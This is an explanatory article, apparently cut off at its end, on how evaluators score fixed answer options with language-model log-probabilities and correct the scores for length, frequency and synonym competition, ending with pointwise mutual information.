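# Correcting a language model's answer scores by subtracting their unconditional log-probability

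## How a language model scores a fixed set of answers

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers can use these probabilities to run a multiple-choice test without having the model write anything. They compute the probability of each answer after the question and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method takes little computation, but a known flaw is that an answer's probability depends on its length and how often people write it, as well as on how well it fits the question. A common correction takes the answer's log-probability after the question and subtracts its log-probability without the question. Researchers usually call the difference a pointwise mutual information (PMI) score.

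### Tokens and log-probabilities

Language models work on tokens, the pieces into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, according to *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The tokens a model can handle make up its vocabulary. Given any text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate a chatbot's reply, software repeatedly selects a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

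A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, but most answers are longer than one token. EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that maintains widely used evaluation software, notes that there is more than one way to score a longer string. The simplest is to use the chain rule of probability. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Whirlpool bath" into "Whirl", "pool" and "bath". The probability of the whole answer is then the probability of "Whirl" given the question, times the probability of "pool" given the question and "Whirl", times the probability of "bath" given the question, "Whirl" and "pool".

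The product of many token probabilities can be too small to store. An answer of 25 tokens, each with probability 0.01, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Evaluation software therefore adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the answer's log-probability is about −115, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Using logarithms doesn't change the ranking of the answers, because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm.

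### The conditional score

Call the text before the answer the *context*, *x*, and the answer string the *completion*, *y*, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. The *conditional score* is the log-probability of the completion given the context, summed over its tokens:

$$s(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the completion. If one completion scores *d* points higher than another, it is *e*ᵈ times as probable, or about 2.7 times for a one-point difference.

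*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how software obtains the sum in one run of the model. The software joins the context and the completion, drops the last token and feeds in the rest. The model outputs a next-token distribution at every position at once, so at each of the last *m* positions the software looks up the log-probability of the completion token that comes next. It adds up these log-probabilities, then runs the same steps for the other answers. A question with four options takes at most four runs. It takes fewer if one option is a single token, because the output for another option already includes that token's probability.

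The tokenizer may split the prompt and answer differently when they are joined than when they are separate, and then the software scores a token sequence that rarely appeared in training. Biderman and colleagues avoid most of these mismatches by moving the space at the end of the prompt to the front of the answer.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, whereas a person taking a test picks from the listed options. Some of that probability goes to "Bathtub" or "I don't know", even if neither is listed. Even a good answer can therefore have a tiny probability, so a conditional score means little unless it is compared with another.

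### Why evaluators score given strings

A fixed list of answers makes the task more artificial, but it removes the need to judge whether an answer the model wrote itself is right. That judgment is hard because the same answer can be written in many ways. The best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, which are the things under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluation.

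The second reason is that people often want to measure models that can't reliably produce a well-formed reply. A *base model*, which has been trained on large amounts of text but not tuned to follow instructions, may well continue a question with another question. Small models, and large ones early in their training, have the same trouble. Scoring given strings still yields a usable ranking because the model doesn't have to write a reply. This is important to developers, who have to compare partly trained models before deciding how to use the rest of their computing budget.

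Scoring a fixed answer also takes less computation than generating one. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), scoring takes one forward step through the model, while generation takes one step per token. The result is also repeatable because it involves no random sampling, except when answers nearly tie. In that case, small floating-point differences between machines or batch sizes can flip the choice, according to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024).

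Biderman and colleagues concede that generated text is closer to what people use chatbots for. Many commercial providers also withhold log-probabilities or restrict access to them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, therefore ranks answers by log-likelihood for open-weight models and uses generated text for closed ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, instead scores answer strings for base models and uses generated text for instruction-tuned ones.

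Researchers also use this method outside exams. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) studies beliefs by scoring six fixed replies to each situation, without generating any text, and takes the reply with the highest score per token as the model's choice. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at, sums over whole candidate answers because the probability of the first token alone often doesn't match what a model goes on to generate. Unlike that test, the study of beliefs has no correct answers, so a bias in its scores is harder to notice than it would be in a maths test.

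### Cloze and listed options

An evaluator must also decide whether to include the options in the context. The *cloze format* leaves them out, and the software scores each full answer text as a continuation of the question. The *listed-options format* includes them, usually with letters, and the software scores either the letters or the full texts. Here is one question in both formats, with templates like those of Gu and colleagues. The question is taken from Holtzman and colleagues and originally comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

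| | Cloze | Listed options |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Question: A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?<br>Answer: | Question: A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?<br>A. Coffee cup<br>B. Whirlpool bath<br>C. Cup<br>D. Puddle<br>Answer: |
| Completions to score | "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup", "Puddle" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |

Scoring each answer's letter looks like a better design than scoring its text. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue that the cloze format mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of language. Asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, a model may give the real line a low score because Shakespeare's English is unusual. Letters are all short and have no grammar to affect the score.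 They also need one run per question instead of one per answer, and the model can take all the options into account together. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense in the cloze format, because the model doesn't see the other options.

Scoring letters requires the model to connect each letter with its answer, and not every model can. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and "A" scored highest. When they swapped pizza and French beans, "A" still scored highest. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, GPT-3 scored 75.2% with uncorrected cloze scores and 70.8% with letters. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on program code, scored 80.8% with uncorrected cloze scores and 97.4% with letters.

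Later work found the same split across many more models. On the harder part of ARC, a collection of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that Falcon-7B scored 40.2% in the cloze format but 25.9%, about chance, with letters. Mistral-7B, a model of the same size, scored 50.1% in the cloze format and 72.4% with letters. A model can also gain the ability to answer with letters partway through training. Gu and colleagues tracked the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Its score with letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, but its cloze score was rising well before then. Gu and colleagues therefore run both formats in their evaluation standard and keep the better score.

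The cloze format is still used for the models that are hardest to measure in other ways, which are small models and models early in training. Every new model passes through an early stage, and developers keep training small ones to try out data. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, the account of a competition on evaluating models early in training, gives the cloze version of MMLU as a baseline that recovers informative learning curves where the usual format fails. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared formats by how clear and steady a signal they give during training. The cloze format won 76% of its pairwise comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters and 61% for three larger models, while the letter format's win rate rose from 20% to 38%. They call the shift suggestive, which seems right with only three larger models. The wording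 of an answer can distort its score more in the cloze format than in any other.

### Three implementations of one benchmark

Such details can greatly change a model's score. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models noticed that the MMLU scores of LLaMA, Meta's model family, were far below those in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the gap to the evaluation code. Three implementations of MMLU were in use, and their prompts were nearly identical and all listed the options, but the implementations differed in what they scored.

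The original code by the benchmark's creators compared only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, had the model generate a token, so the model got no credit if an unrelated word was more probable than the correct letter. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, which at the time scored each letter together with the full text of its answer.

| Model | Original: four letters | HELM: generated letter | Harness, January 2023: letter and full text |
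|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Falcon-40B ranks third in the first two columns and first in the last. GPT-NeoX-20B does no better than guessing when answers are scored by letter and clearly better when they are scored by full text, while the LLaMA models lose about 13 to 15 points from the same change. Each column is an "MMLU score", so a reader who compared LLaMA-65B's 0.488 with the published 0.637 might have concluded that training had gone badly wrong.

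Contributors to the Harness soon changed its MMLU code to match the original. According to EleutherAI's current documentation, users choose the format explicitly by adding "mcqa", "cloze" or "generate" to a task's name. Giving users this choice does not settle which format is right. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two defensible setups and got largely reversed rankings (a Kendall's tau of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite). The setups differed in format, length correction and several other settings, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of them.

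### The cup and the whirlpool bath

This example uses two options from the earlier bath question in the cloze format, with invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. "Cup" is one token, and its conditional score is −7. "Whirlpool bath" is three tokens with log-probabilities of −9, −0.5 and −2.5, which sum to a conditional score of −12.

The model's answer is "Cup" because it has the higher score. The gap is 5 points, and *e*⁵ is about 148, so "Cup" is about 148 times as probable as the only one of the four options in which a person could submerge himself.

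A model that hasn't learned what people bathe in could produce those scores. But so could a model that has learned this and still scores "Cup" higher because it is a short, common word that follows all sorts of text, while "Whirlpool bath" is rare. The two conditional scores are not enough to determine how much of the 5-point gap comes from the question and how much comes from the answer strings.

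## Why raw log-probability favours short and common answers

"Whirlpool bath" may score below "Cup" because it is longer, because people rarely write it, or because some of the probability goes to "Bathtub" and other names for the same thing. These causes tend to occur together, since a rare phrase is often long and often has a more common synonym. Correcting for one can leave the others in place, so it helps to separate them.

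A low probability for "whirlpool bath" can be accurate, because the phrase is an unlikely continuation of most texts, including questions about bathing. The problem is using its conditional score to decide which listed answer is right.

### Length

No token's log-probability is above zero, so extending a string can never raise its conditional score. For example, "Cup holder" can't score above "Cup". A long but predictable answer can still outscore a short, surprising one with different wording, but answers with more tokens usually score lower, a tendency researchers call *length bias*.

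Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how strong the preference for short answers can be in machine translation. A translation model scores its output with the same sum of log-probabilities, using the source sentence as the context. The output ends when the model produces an end-of-sentence token, so the shortest possible output is that token alone, which is an empty translation. Translation software normally uses beam search, which extends only a few promising partial translations at a time and can miss the one with the highest score. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it. Scores only fall as a translation grows, so their program can drop any partial translation that scores below a complete one.

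They ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. For 51.8% of them, the highest-scoring translation was the empty one. Beam search with ten partial translations never returned an empty output and scored 30.3 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored 2.1. Beam search produced sensible German only because it kept missing the output that the model scored highest. The other models had the same problem to different degrees. Even the strongest of the four, a highly optimised competition entry, scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of the sentences.

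For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending at once, so the empty translation scores −6.9. A 20-token translation with a probability of 0.8 per token scores higher, at −4.5, but a 40-token translation with the same probability per token scores lower, at −8.9. In Stahlberg and Byrne's data, the empty translation had the highest score for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

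When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many of the highest-scoring ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long. They concluded that the models had a general bias towards short outputs.

The bias may be larger than the arithmetic alone would produce. Holtzman and colleagues mention that language models may assign too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step. If a model misallocated 5% of the probability at each step, a one-token answer would keep 95% of the probability it should have, and a 20-token answer only 36%.

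The translation figures don't show how often length decides a multiple-choice question, because these tests have no empty option and their answers often differ in length by only a few tokens. Short answers have another advantage on these tests, because the raw score usually leaves out any end marker and so measures the chance that a generated text starts with the answer. The score for "Cup" therefore includes the probability of texts that continue as "Cup holder" or "Cup of tea".

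### Frequency

Some strings are likely after almost any text, and the conditional score favours them. This is *frequency bias*. Bayes' rule shows where it comes from:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P(y) + \log P(x \mid y) - \log P(x)$$

The first term measures how probable the answer is in general, and the second measures how probable the question would be given that answer. The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If one answer is 1,000 times as probable in general as another, its first term is 6.9 higher (the natural log of 1,000). The other answer can rank higher only if its second term is greater by more than 6.9.

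McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this argument to predict errors on tasks that have only one correct output. One of their tasks was decoding a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The coded message fully determines the answer, so it shouldn't matter whether the answer is an ordinary sentence. But if a model can't decode perfectly, several outputs remain possible, and the more ordinary ones have a higher prior probability. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they used Bayes' rule, not that they carry it out internally.

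To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unexpected ones, and a very improbable set by shuffling the words of that set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for ordinary sentences and 53% for improbable ones. Some of its mistakes show a pull towards familiar words. Given a coded sentence about someone called "Annathon" and some "Copyright Users", GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth" and "Prophetic Users".

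Length can hardly explain these results, because every replacement word had the same number of letters and tokens as the word it replaced, so the experiment is good evidence that frequency has an effect of its own. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models, because McCoy and colleagues tested June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had them write answers instead of scoring a list, and asked for the answer directly, although step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy considerably. But Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities, so a newer model's conditional scores still contain the general probability of each answer.

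Favouring common answers helps if the common answer is usually the right one, as it may be in everyday text. But whoever writes a test chooses the options, and can easily put a rare correct answer beside a common wrong one.

### Surface form competition

A *surface form* is the particular string that expresses an answer. Strings with the same meaning divide a limited amount of probability between them, which Holtzman and colleagues named *surface form competition*. In the bath question, any probability that goes to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". Even spellings that differ only in capitalization compete this way.

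The paper's second example is the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives the higher probability to "USA". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives the higher probability to "Canada".

Suppose a model gives 5% of its probability to "Canada" and 90% to names for the United States, including 25% to "USA" and 0.01% to "U.S. of A." The test counts only the string listed as an answer. If that string is "USA", it is five times as probable as "Canada". If it is "U.S. of A.", "Canada" is 500 times as probable, even though the total for the United States is still 90%.

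Competition from synonyms lowers an answer's score fairly little unless the answer is itself a rarely used synonym. If ten names for a country were equally common, each would get a tenth of the country's probability, and listing only one would lower the score by 2.3 points. "U.S. of A." loses 9.1 points in the example because it gets only one part in 9,000. Frequency bias also occurs without synonyms. "Canada" is a much more common word than "Belize", and neither has a common alternative name.

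Holtzman and colleagues also give scores for two answers that mean almost the same thing. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first about 55 times as probable. They then put each time first and scored the statement that the bar closed. Both scores were about −12. They attribute this to removing surface form competition, since only one string is now being scored. But using one string also removes any difference in length and frequency. The example shows that the original gap came from the wording of the answers, but not how much of it came from competition.

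Whether competition lowers test accuracy is a separate question. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that can be tested only once there is a way to measure competition.

### Dividing by length

The usual remedy for length bias is *length normalisation*, which divides the conditional score by the length of the completion. With length in tokens, the result is the average log-probability per token:

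$$s_{\text{token}}(y \mid x) = \frac{s(y \mid x)}{m}$$

In the running example, "Cup" has one token, so averaging per token leaves its score at −7. "Whirlpool bath" has three tokens, so its score rises from −12 to −4, and it wins. Averaging takes little extra computation because it reuses the numbers the software already has. The method is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what language models know back to their training data, uses it to reduce the bias between shorter and longer answers.

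Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation on the part of their data for which the slower search finished. Without it, the highest-scoring translations were 0.74 times as long as they should have been and had a BLEU score of 27.2. With it, the ratio was 1.03 and BLEU rose to 36.4. Ordinary beam search without normalisation still did slightly better, at 37.0. Dividing by length had roughly corrected the length, but the highest-scoring translations were still no better than those from an imperfect search. Stahlberg and Byrne also object that the method has no justification in probability theory, because an average of log-probabilities is not the log-probability of the answer.

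Dividing log-probability by length does not change the ranking of equally long answers. If "Cup" and "Puddle" are one token each, they stay in the same order even if one is much more common than the other. The method can therefore reduce frequency bias only where rarer answers are also longer.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

A per-token score depends on how the tokenizer splits each answer. Suppose a second model gives "Cup" and "Whirlpool bath" the same probabilities as the first, but its tokenizer splits "Cup" into "C" and "up". The average for "Cup" is then −7/2 = −3.5, which is higher than the −4 for "Whirlpool bath", so the two models choose different answers even though each string has the same probability under both.

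Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this, because neither number depends on the tokenizer.

| Conditional score divided by | "Cup" | "Whirlpool bath" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7 | −12 | "Cup" |
| Tokens, first tokenizer (1 and 3) | −7 | −4 | "Whirlpool bath" |
| Tokens, second tokenizer (2 and 3) | −3.5 | −4 | "Cup" |
| Characters or bytes (3 and 14) | −2.33 | −0.86 | "Whirlpool bath" |

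For this reason, EleutherAI decided against per-token scores in its Evaluation Harness. The Harness reports accuracy from raw scores as "acc" and accuracy from per-byte scores as "acc_norm". GPT-3's developers used per-token averages for most of their tasks. Published accuracies called "normalised" may therefore come from different calculations.

Counting characters and counting bytes give the same result in plain English text, where each letter takes one byte. In UTF-8, a Greek or Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. The choice between characters and bytes doesn't affect the ranking if every character in every option takes the same number of bytes. It can matter when a question mixes scripts, because a Chinese option has more bytes per character than an English one.

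Dividing by characters seems to help modestly in practice. Qian and colleagues compared how clear a signal each setup gives during training. For models with 2 billion parameters, per-character scores won 55% of their pairwise comparisons, where 50% would mean no advantage. They lost in Spanish. They did better overall mainly because they separated the best model's results more clearly from chance. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the scores treat short and long answers fairly.

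### Token count as a rough measure of frequency

Length normalisation may work partly because it corrects for how rare an answer is. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in an answer is a rough estimate of its rarity.

The argument starts from byte pair encoding, a common way to build a tokenizer. The procedure begins with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. Most of the resulting tokens are about equally frequent. If each had a frequency of one in 10,000, then ignoring the effect of neighbouring tokens, a one-token answer would have an estimated log-probability of −9.2 and a three-token answer −27.6. Under this assumption, the number of tokens in an answer is proportional to its rarity, measured as negative log-probability.

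If Holtzman and colleagues are right, dividing by the token count does something similar to correcting for the answer's unconditional probability. They note that the two operations still differ, since the first divides by the token count and the second subtracts a log-probability. They offer the idea as a conjecture and didn't test it directly.

The estimate also treats tokens as independent. After "Whirl", the token "pool" is far more likely than one in 10,000, and in the running example it lowers the score by only half a point. Counting three tokens therefore makes "Whirlpool bath" look rarer than it is. The same is true of any long answer whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so a correction based on token count can raise the scores of such answers too much.

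### Over-correction and Bayesian accuracy

Another question might ask what to pour tea into, with the options "Cup" and "Cup holder". "Cup" is one token with a log-probability of −2. "Cup holder" adds a second token with a log-probability of −1, for a total of −3. The right answer, "Cup", therefore has the higher raw score, but length normalisation ranks "Cup holder" first because its average is −1.5, compared with −2 for "Cup". Another token always lowers the sum, but it raises the average whenever its log-probability is above the average so far. Predictable words at the end of an answer can therefore improve its normalised score without making it a better answer.

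*LBR* (2026) describes this problem in models that recommend items by generating their names token by token. The models can generate only names in a catalogue, so after the first part of a long name, few continuations may be possible, and the remaining tokens have probabilities close to 1. Longer names contain a higher share of these predictable tokens, so length normalisation can favour them. Developers can weaken the correction by dividing the log-probability by *m*ᵅ, where *m* is the number of tokens, α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 gives the ordinary average. In *LBR*'s experiments, recommendations were often best with α close to 0, which left much of the original length bias in place. The effect may be weaker in a multiple-choice test, because tokens are less predictable in free text than in a catalogue.

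Raw scores tend to penalise longer answers, as expected, but *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026, accepted at ICML) finds that length normalisation frequently over-corrects and favours them. The bias of either method depends on how answer lengths are distributed, so an evaluator can't assume that normalised accuracy is fairer on every benchmark.

Oostermeijer proposes a third method, *Bayesian accuracy*, which computes the posterior probability of each answer from an explicit prior over answer length. The prior states how probable each length is before the software looks at the answers' scores. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so in logarithms its effect is to add something to the score, whereas length normalisation divides the score. The simplest way to offset a steady loss per token is to add a fixed amount λ for each one:

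$$s_{\lambda}(y \mid x) = s(y \mid x) + \lambda m$$

If scores fall by about 2 points per token for reasons unrelated to the question, adding λ = 2 per token cancels the fall. This has an advantage over dividing by the number of tokens because it doesn't shrink the differences between long answers. Two ten-token answers that are 5 points apart stay 5 points apart, while averaging reduces the gap to half a point and makes it easier for a short answer to score between them.

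Oostermeijer's method removes effects that grow in proportion to answer length. It needs no further runs of the model, because the answer lengths are already known. Across the benchmarks tested, and with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, Oostermeijer reports that it consistently had less length bias than either raw or length-normalised scoring. That is a good reason to prefer it where length is the main problem. Lower length bias doesn't by itself mean higher accuracy, though, and because the method's prior depends only on length, it corrects a common three-token answer and a rare one by the same amount.

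*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* finds that superficial features of the answers can affect both raw and length-normalised scores. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, where longer options can have the advantage. Dividing the score by a power of the answer's length helped when the shorter option was correct and hurt when the longer one was. On average, the gain was small or negative.

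The invented questions show why a rule based only on length can fail. "Whirlpool bath" has two more tokens than "Cup" and starts 5 points behind, so it wins only if λ is above 2.5. "Cup holder" has one more token and starts 1 point behind, so "Cup" wins the tea question only if λ is below 1. No single λ gives the right answer to both questions. The correction has to depend on which words an answer contains as well as how many tokens it has.

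## Subtracting the unconditional score and what it does to the ranking

Correcting a score for the answer's wording requires an estimate of how probable those words are without the question. An evaluator can get this estimate from the tested model by scoring the answer again after a neutral text such as "Answer:" instead of the question. The evaluator then subtracts this second score from the conditional score.

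### The PMI score

The neutral text is the *baseline prompt*, *u*, which can also be empty. A completion's log-probability after it, again summed over tokens, is the *baseline score*, *b*(*y*). The *PMI score* is the conditional score minus the baseline score:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = s(y \mid x) - b(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid u)}$$

Suppose the model from the bath example gives "Cup" a baseline score of −8 and "Whirlpool bath" a baseline score of −19. Like the conditional scores, these numbers are invented.

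| | "Cup" | "Whirlpool bath" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional score | −7 | −12 | "Cup" |
| Baseline score | −8 | −19 | "Cup" |
| PMI score | −7 − (−8) = 1 | −12 − (−19) = 7 | "Whirlpool bath" |

"Whirlpool bath" now ranks first. After the question, "Cup" is still about 148 times as probable as "Whirlpool bath", but the question raised the probability of "Cup" only by a factor of *e*¹, or about 2.7, compared with *e*⁷, or about 1,100, for "Whirlpool bath". A PMI score of zero means the question doesn't change an answer's probability, and a negative score means the question lowers it.

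Both scores are sums over the same tokens, so the subtraction also works token by token, which is how *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) writes it. Suppose the tokens "Whirl", "pool" and "bath" have baseline log-probabilities of −15, −0.5 and −3.5. Their conditional log-probabilities were −9, −0.5 and −2.5, so "Whirl" adds 6 points to the PMI score and "bath" adds 1. The token "pool" adds nothing because it is as predictable after "Whirl" with the question as without it.

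Subtracting the baseline score can help with the tea question, where length normalisation wrongly put "Cup holder" ahead of "Cup". After the question, "Cup" has a log-probability of −2, and "holder" adds −1. The baseline score of "Cup" is −8, so its PMI score is −2 − (−8) = 6. If "holder" has a baseline log-probability of −0.5 after "Cup", "Cup holder" gets −3 − (−8.5) = 5.5, and "Cup" stays ahead. But if "holder" has a baseline log-probability of −3, "Cup holder" gets −3 − (−11) = 8 and ranks first. An extra token raises the PMI score whenever it is more probable given the question than in the baseline, even if the answer is wrong.

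*Dual-objective Language Models* describes the correction in its text as dividing one log-likelihood by the other, but its formula divides the probabilities, which is the same as subtracting the logarithms. Dividing log-likelihoods and subtracting them can rank answers differently. If conditioning raises one answer's log-probability from −4 to −2 and another's from −30 to −20, subtraction gives them scores of 2 and 10, so the second ranks higher. Dividing the conditional log-probability by the unconditional one gives 0.5 and 0.67, and the first ranks higher because a lower ratio means a larger proportional improvement.

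The correction requires about one extra run of the model per answer, on a very short text. If every question has the same options, such as "yes" and "no", the evaluator can compute their baseline scores once and reuse them.

### When a rarer answer overtakes a common one

Let *c* be a common answer that leads on the conditional score and *r* a rarer one that trails it. The difference between their PMI scores is:

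$$\text{PMI}(x, r) - \text{PMI}(x, c) = \big[b(c) - b(r)\big] - \big[s(c \mid x) - s(r \mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket is how far *r* trails without the question (its *baseline deficit*), and the second is how far it trails with the question (its *conditional deficit*). The rarer answer overtakes the more common one exactly when its baseline deficit is larger than its conditional deficit. "Whirlpool bath" trails "Cup" by 11 points without the question and by 5 with it, so it leads by 6 after the subtraction. If its baseline score had been −13, both deficits would have been 5 and the answers would have tied. At −12, "Cup" would still have won.

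Subtracting the unconditional score doesn't change the order of two answers with the same unconditional score, however low that score is. Subtraction therefore changes the ranking little when the options are phrases of about equal familiarity, but it can change the ranking a lot when one option is a technical term and another is an everyday word.

The rule doesn't depend on why the deficit shrank, and a question can make an answer more probable just by being on the same topic. "What could you drink from in a bathroom?" probably raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" far more than that of "Cup", because people write about baths when they write about bathrooms. If the deficit of "Whirlpool bath" fell from 11 points to 9, the rule would wrongly choose it for this question too.

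Rare answers can also reach higher PMI scores. A conditional score can't exceed zero, so a PMI score can't exceed the baseline score with its sign reversed, which is 8 for "Cup" and 19 for "Whirlpool bath". Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, describes this as extra "headroom" for rare events. He holds the strength of an association fixed, using a measure that doesn't depend on how common the two events are, and varies only their probability. As the probability of each event falls from 0.5 to 0.001, their pointwise mutual information rises from 0.68 to 3.96 in base-2 logarithms. The limit hardly matters for "Cup", which could become almost 3,000 times as probable before reaching it, but it does matter for an answer such as "Yes". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5 after the baseline prompt, no question can raise its PMI score above 0.7.

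### How the subtraction can cancel competition between synonyms

Holtzman and colleagues proposed their version of the score to remedy surface form competition. To see how it could work, we can write an answer's probability as the probability of its meaning times the share of that probability that goes to its wording. In the invented example about North America, names for the United States had 90% of the probability after the question, and "U.S. of A." had 1/9,000 of that. Suppose that without the question these names together have 2% of the probability and "Canada" has 1%.

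If "U.S. of A." has the same tiny share of the United States' probability with and without the question, that share cancels in the ratio. The question raises the probability of "U.S. of A." from 2%/9,000 to 90%/9,000, a factor of 45, and raises the probability of "USA" by the same factor. Both names get a PMI score of 3.8, while "Canada", which rose from 1% to 5%, gets 1.6, so the United States ranks first whichever name the test lists.

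The shares cancel only if the question doesn't change them. A question in legal language might raise the share of "United States of America" and lower that of "USA", and the more formal name would then get a higher PMI score even though both mean the same thing. The model's estimates of the shares also have to be accurate. "U.S. of A." is so rare in training data that the estimates of its probability, with and without a question, may both be poor.

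### From word counts to answer scores

The formula is older than language models. The *pointwise mutual information* of two events compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The chance of both events is *P*(*x*) times *P*(*y* | *x*), so *P*(*x*) cancels and the fraction becomes *P*(*y* | *x*) divided by *P*(*y*), which looks the same as the ratio in the PMI score. According to Williams, drug-safety researchers use this ratio without the logarithm to compare how common a side effect is in reports on one drug with how common it is in general.

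Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used the corrected score to find word pairs useful to dictionary editors. They took the definition from a 1961 book by the information theorist Robert Fano and estimated the probabilities by counting words in news text. In 15 million words from 1987, "nurses" came shortly after "doctors" 30 times, and "doctors" came shortly after "a" 41 times. Raw counts therefore rank the pair with "a" higher, but "a" occurred 284,690 times and "nurses" only 241 times. The corrected scores were 10.7 for "doctors" with "nurses" and 0.95 for "a" with "doctors". Church and Hanks ignored pairs with five or fewer joint occurrences because the ratio is unstable when counts are very small.

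Speech recognition researchers were already using mutual information as a training objective in the 1980s. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) applied it to chatbots, which kept giving dull replies. Given "How old are you?", their network gave "I don't know." an average log-probability of −0.79 and "Twenty-five." only −1.64. Averaging had already corrected for length, but the dull reply still scored higher. In the film subtitles Li and colleagues trained on, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know".

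Li and colleagues subtracted a weighted unconditional score from the score of each possible reply. On Twitter conversations, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.86, and the replies became more varied. The researchers had picked the test conversations partly for interesting replies, so dull replies were likely to score poorly. The subtraction also penalises every fluent sentence, because fluent sentences are probable in general, and some replies came out ungrammatical. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first words of a reply. Multiple-choice tests carry less of this risk because the model can only choose from the listed options, which test writers normally make grammatical.

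*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied the idea to the multiple-choice tests ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and RACE (English reading exams from Chinese schools). Instead of using its usual per-token average, it divided each answer's probability given the question by its probability after "Answer: " or "A: ". It used this score on those three tests because it raised accuracy on the development set, the questions set aside for tuning. That is a reasonable way to choose a method for one task, but it gives little evidence of how the method would do on a task picked at random. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that the paper doesn't compare the corrected scores with the per-token ones.

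Holtzman and colleagues then tested the method on 13 datasets and named it *domain conditional PMI*. "Domain conditional" refers to their baseline prompt, a short phrase suited to the task, such as "because" when the answer is a cause. The choice of phrase can matter a great deal, since any error in the difference between two answers' baseline scores changes the difference between their PMI scores by the same amount. Developers still use the correction for selected benchmarks. The LLaMA models' developers applied it to OpenBookQA, according to Gu and colleagues, and *Dual-objective Language Models* applies it to OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC.

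### Ranking answers by how probable they make the question

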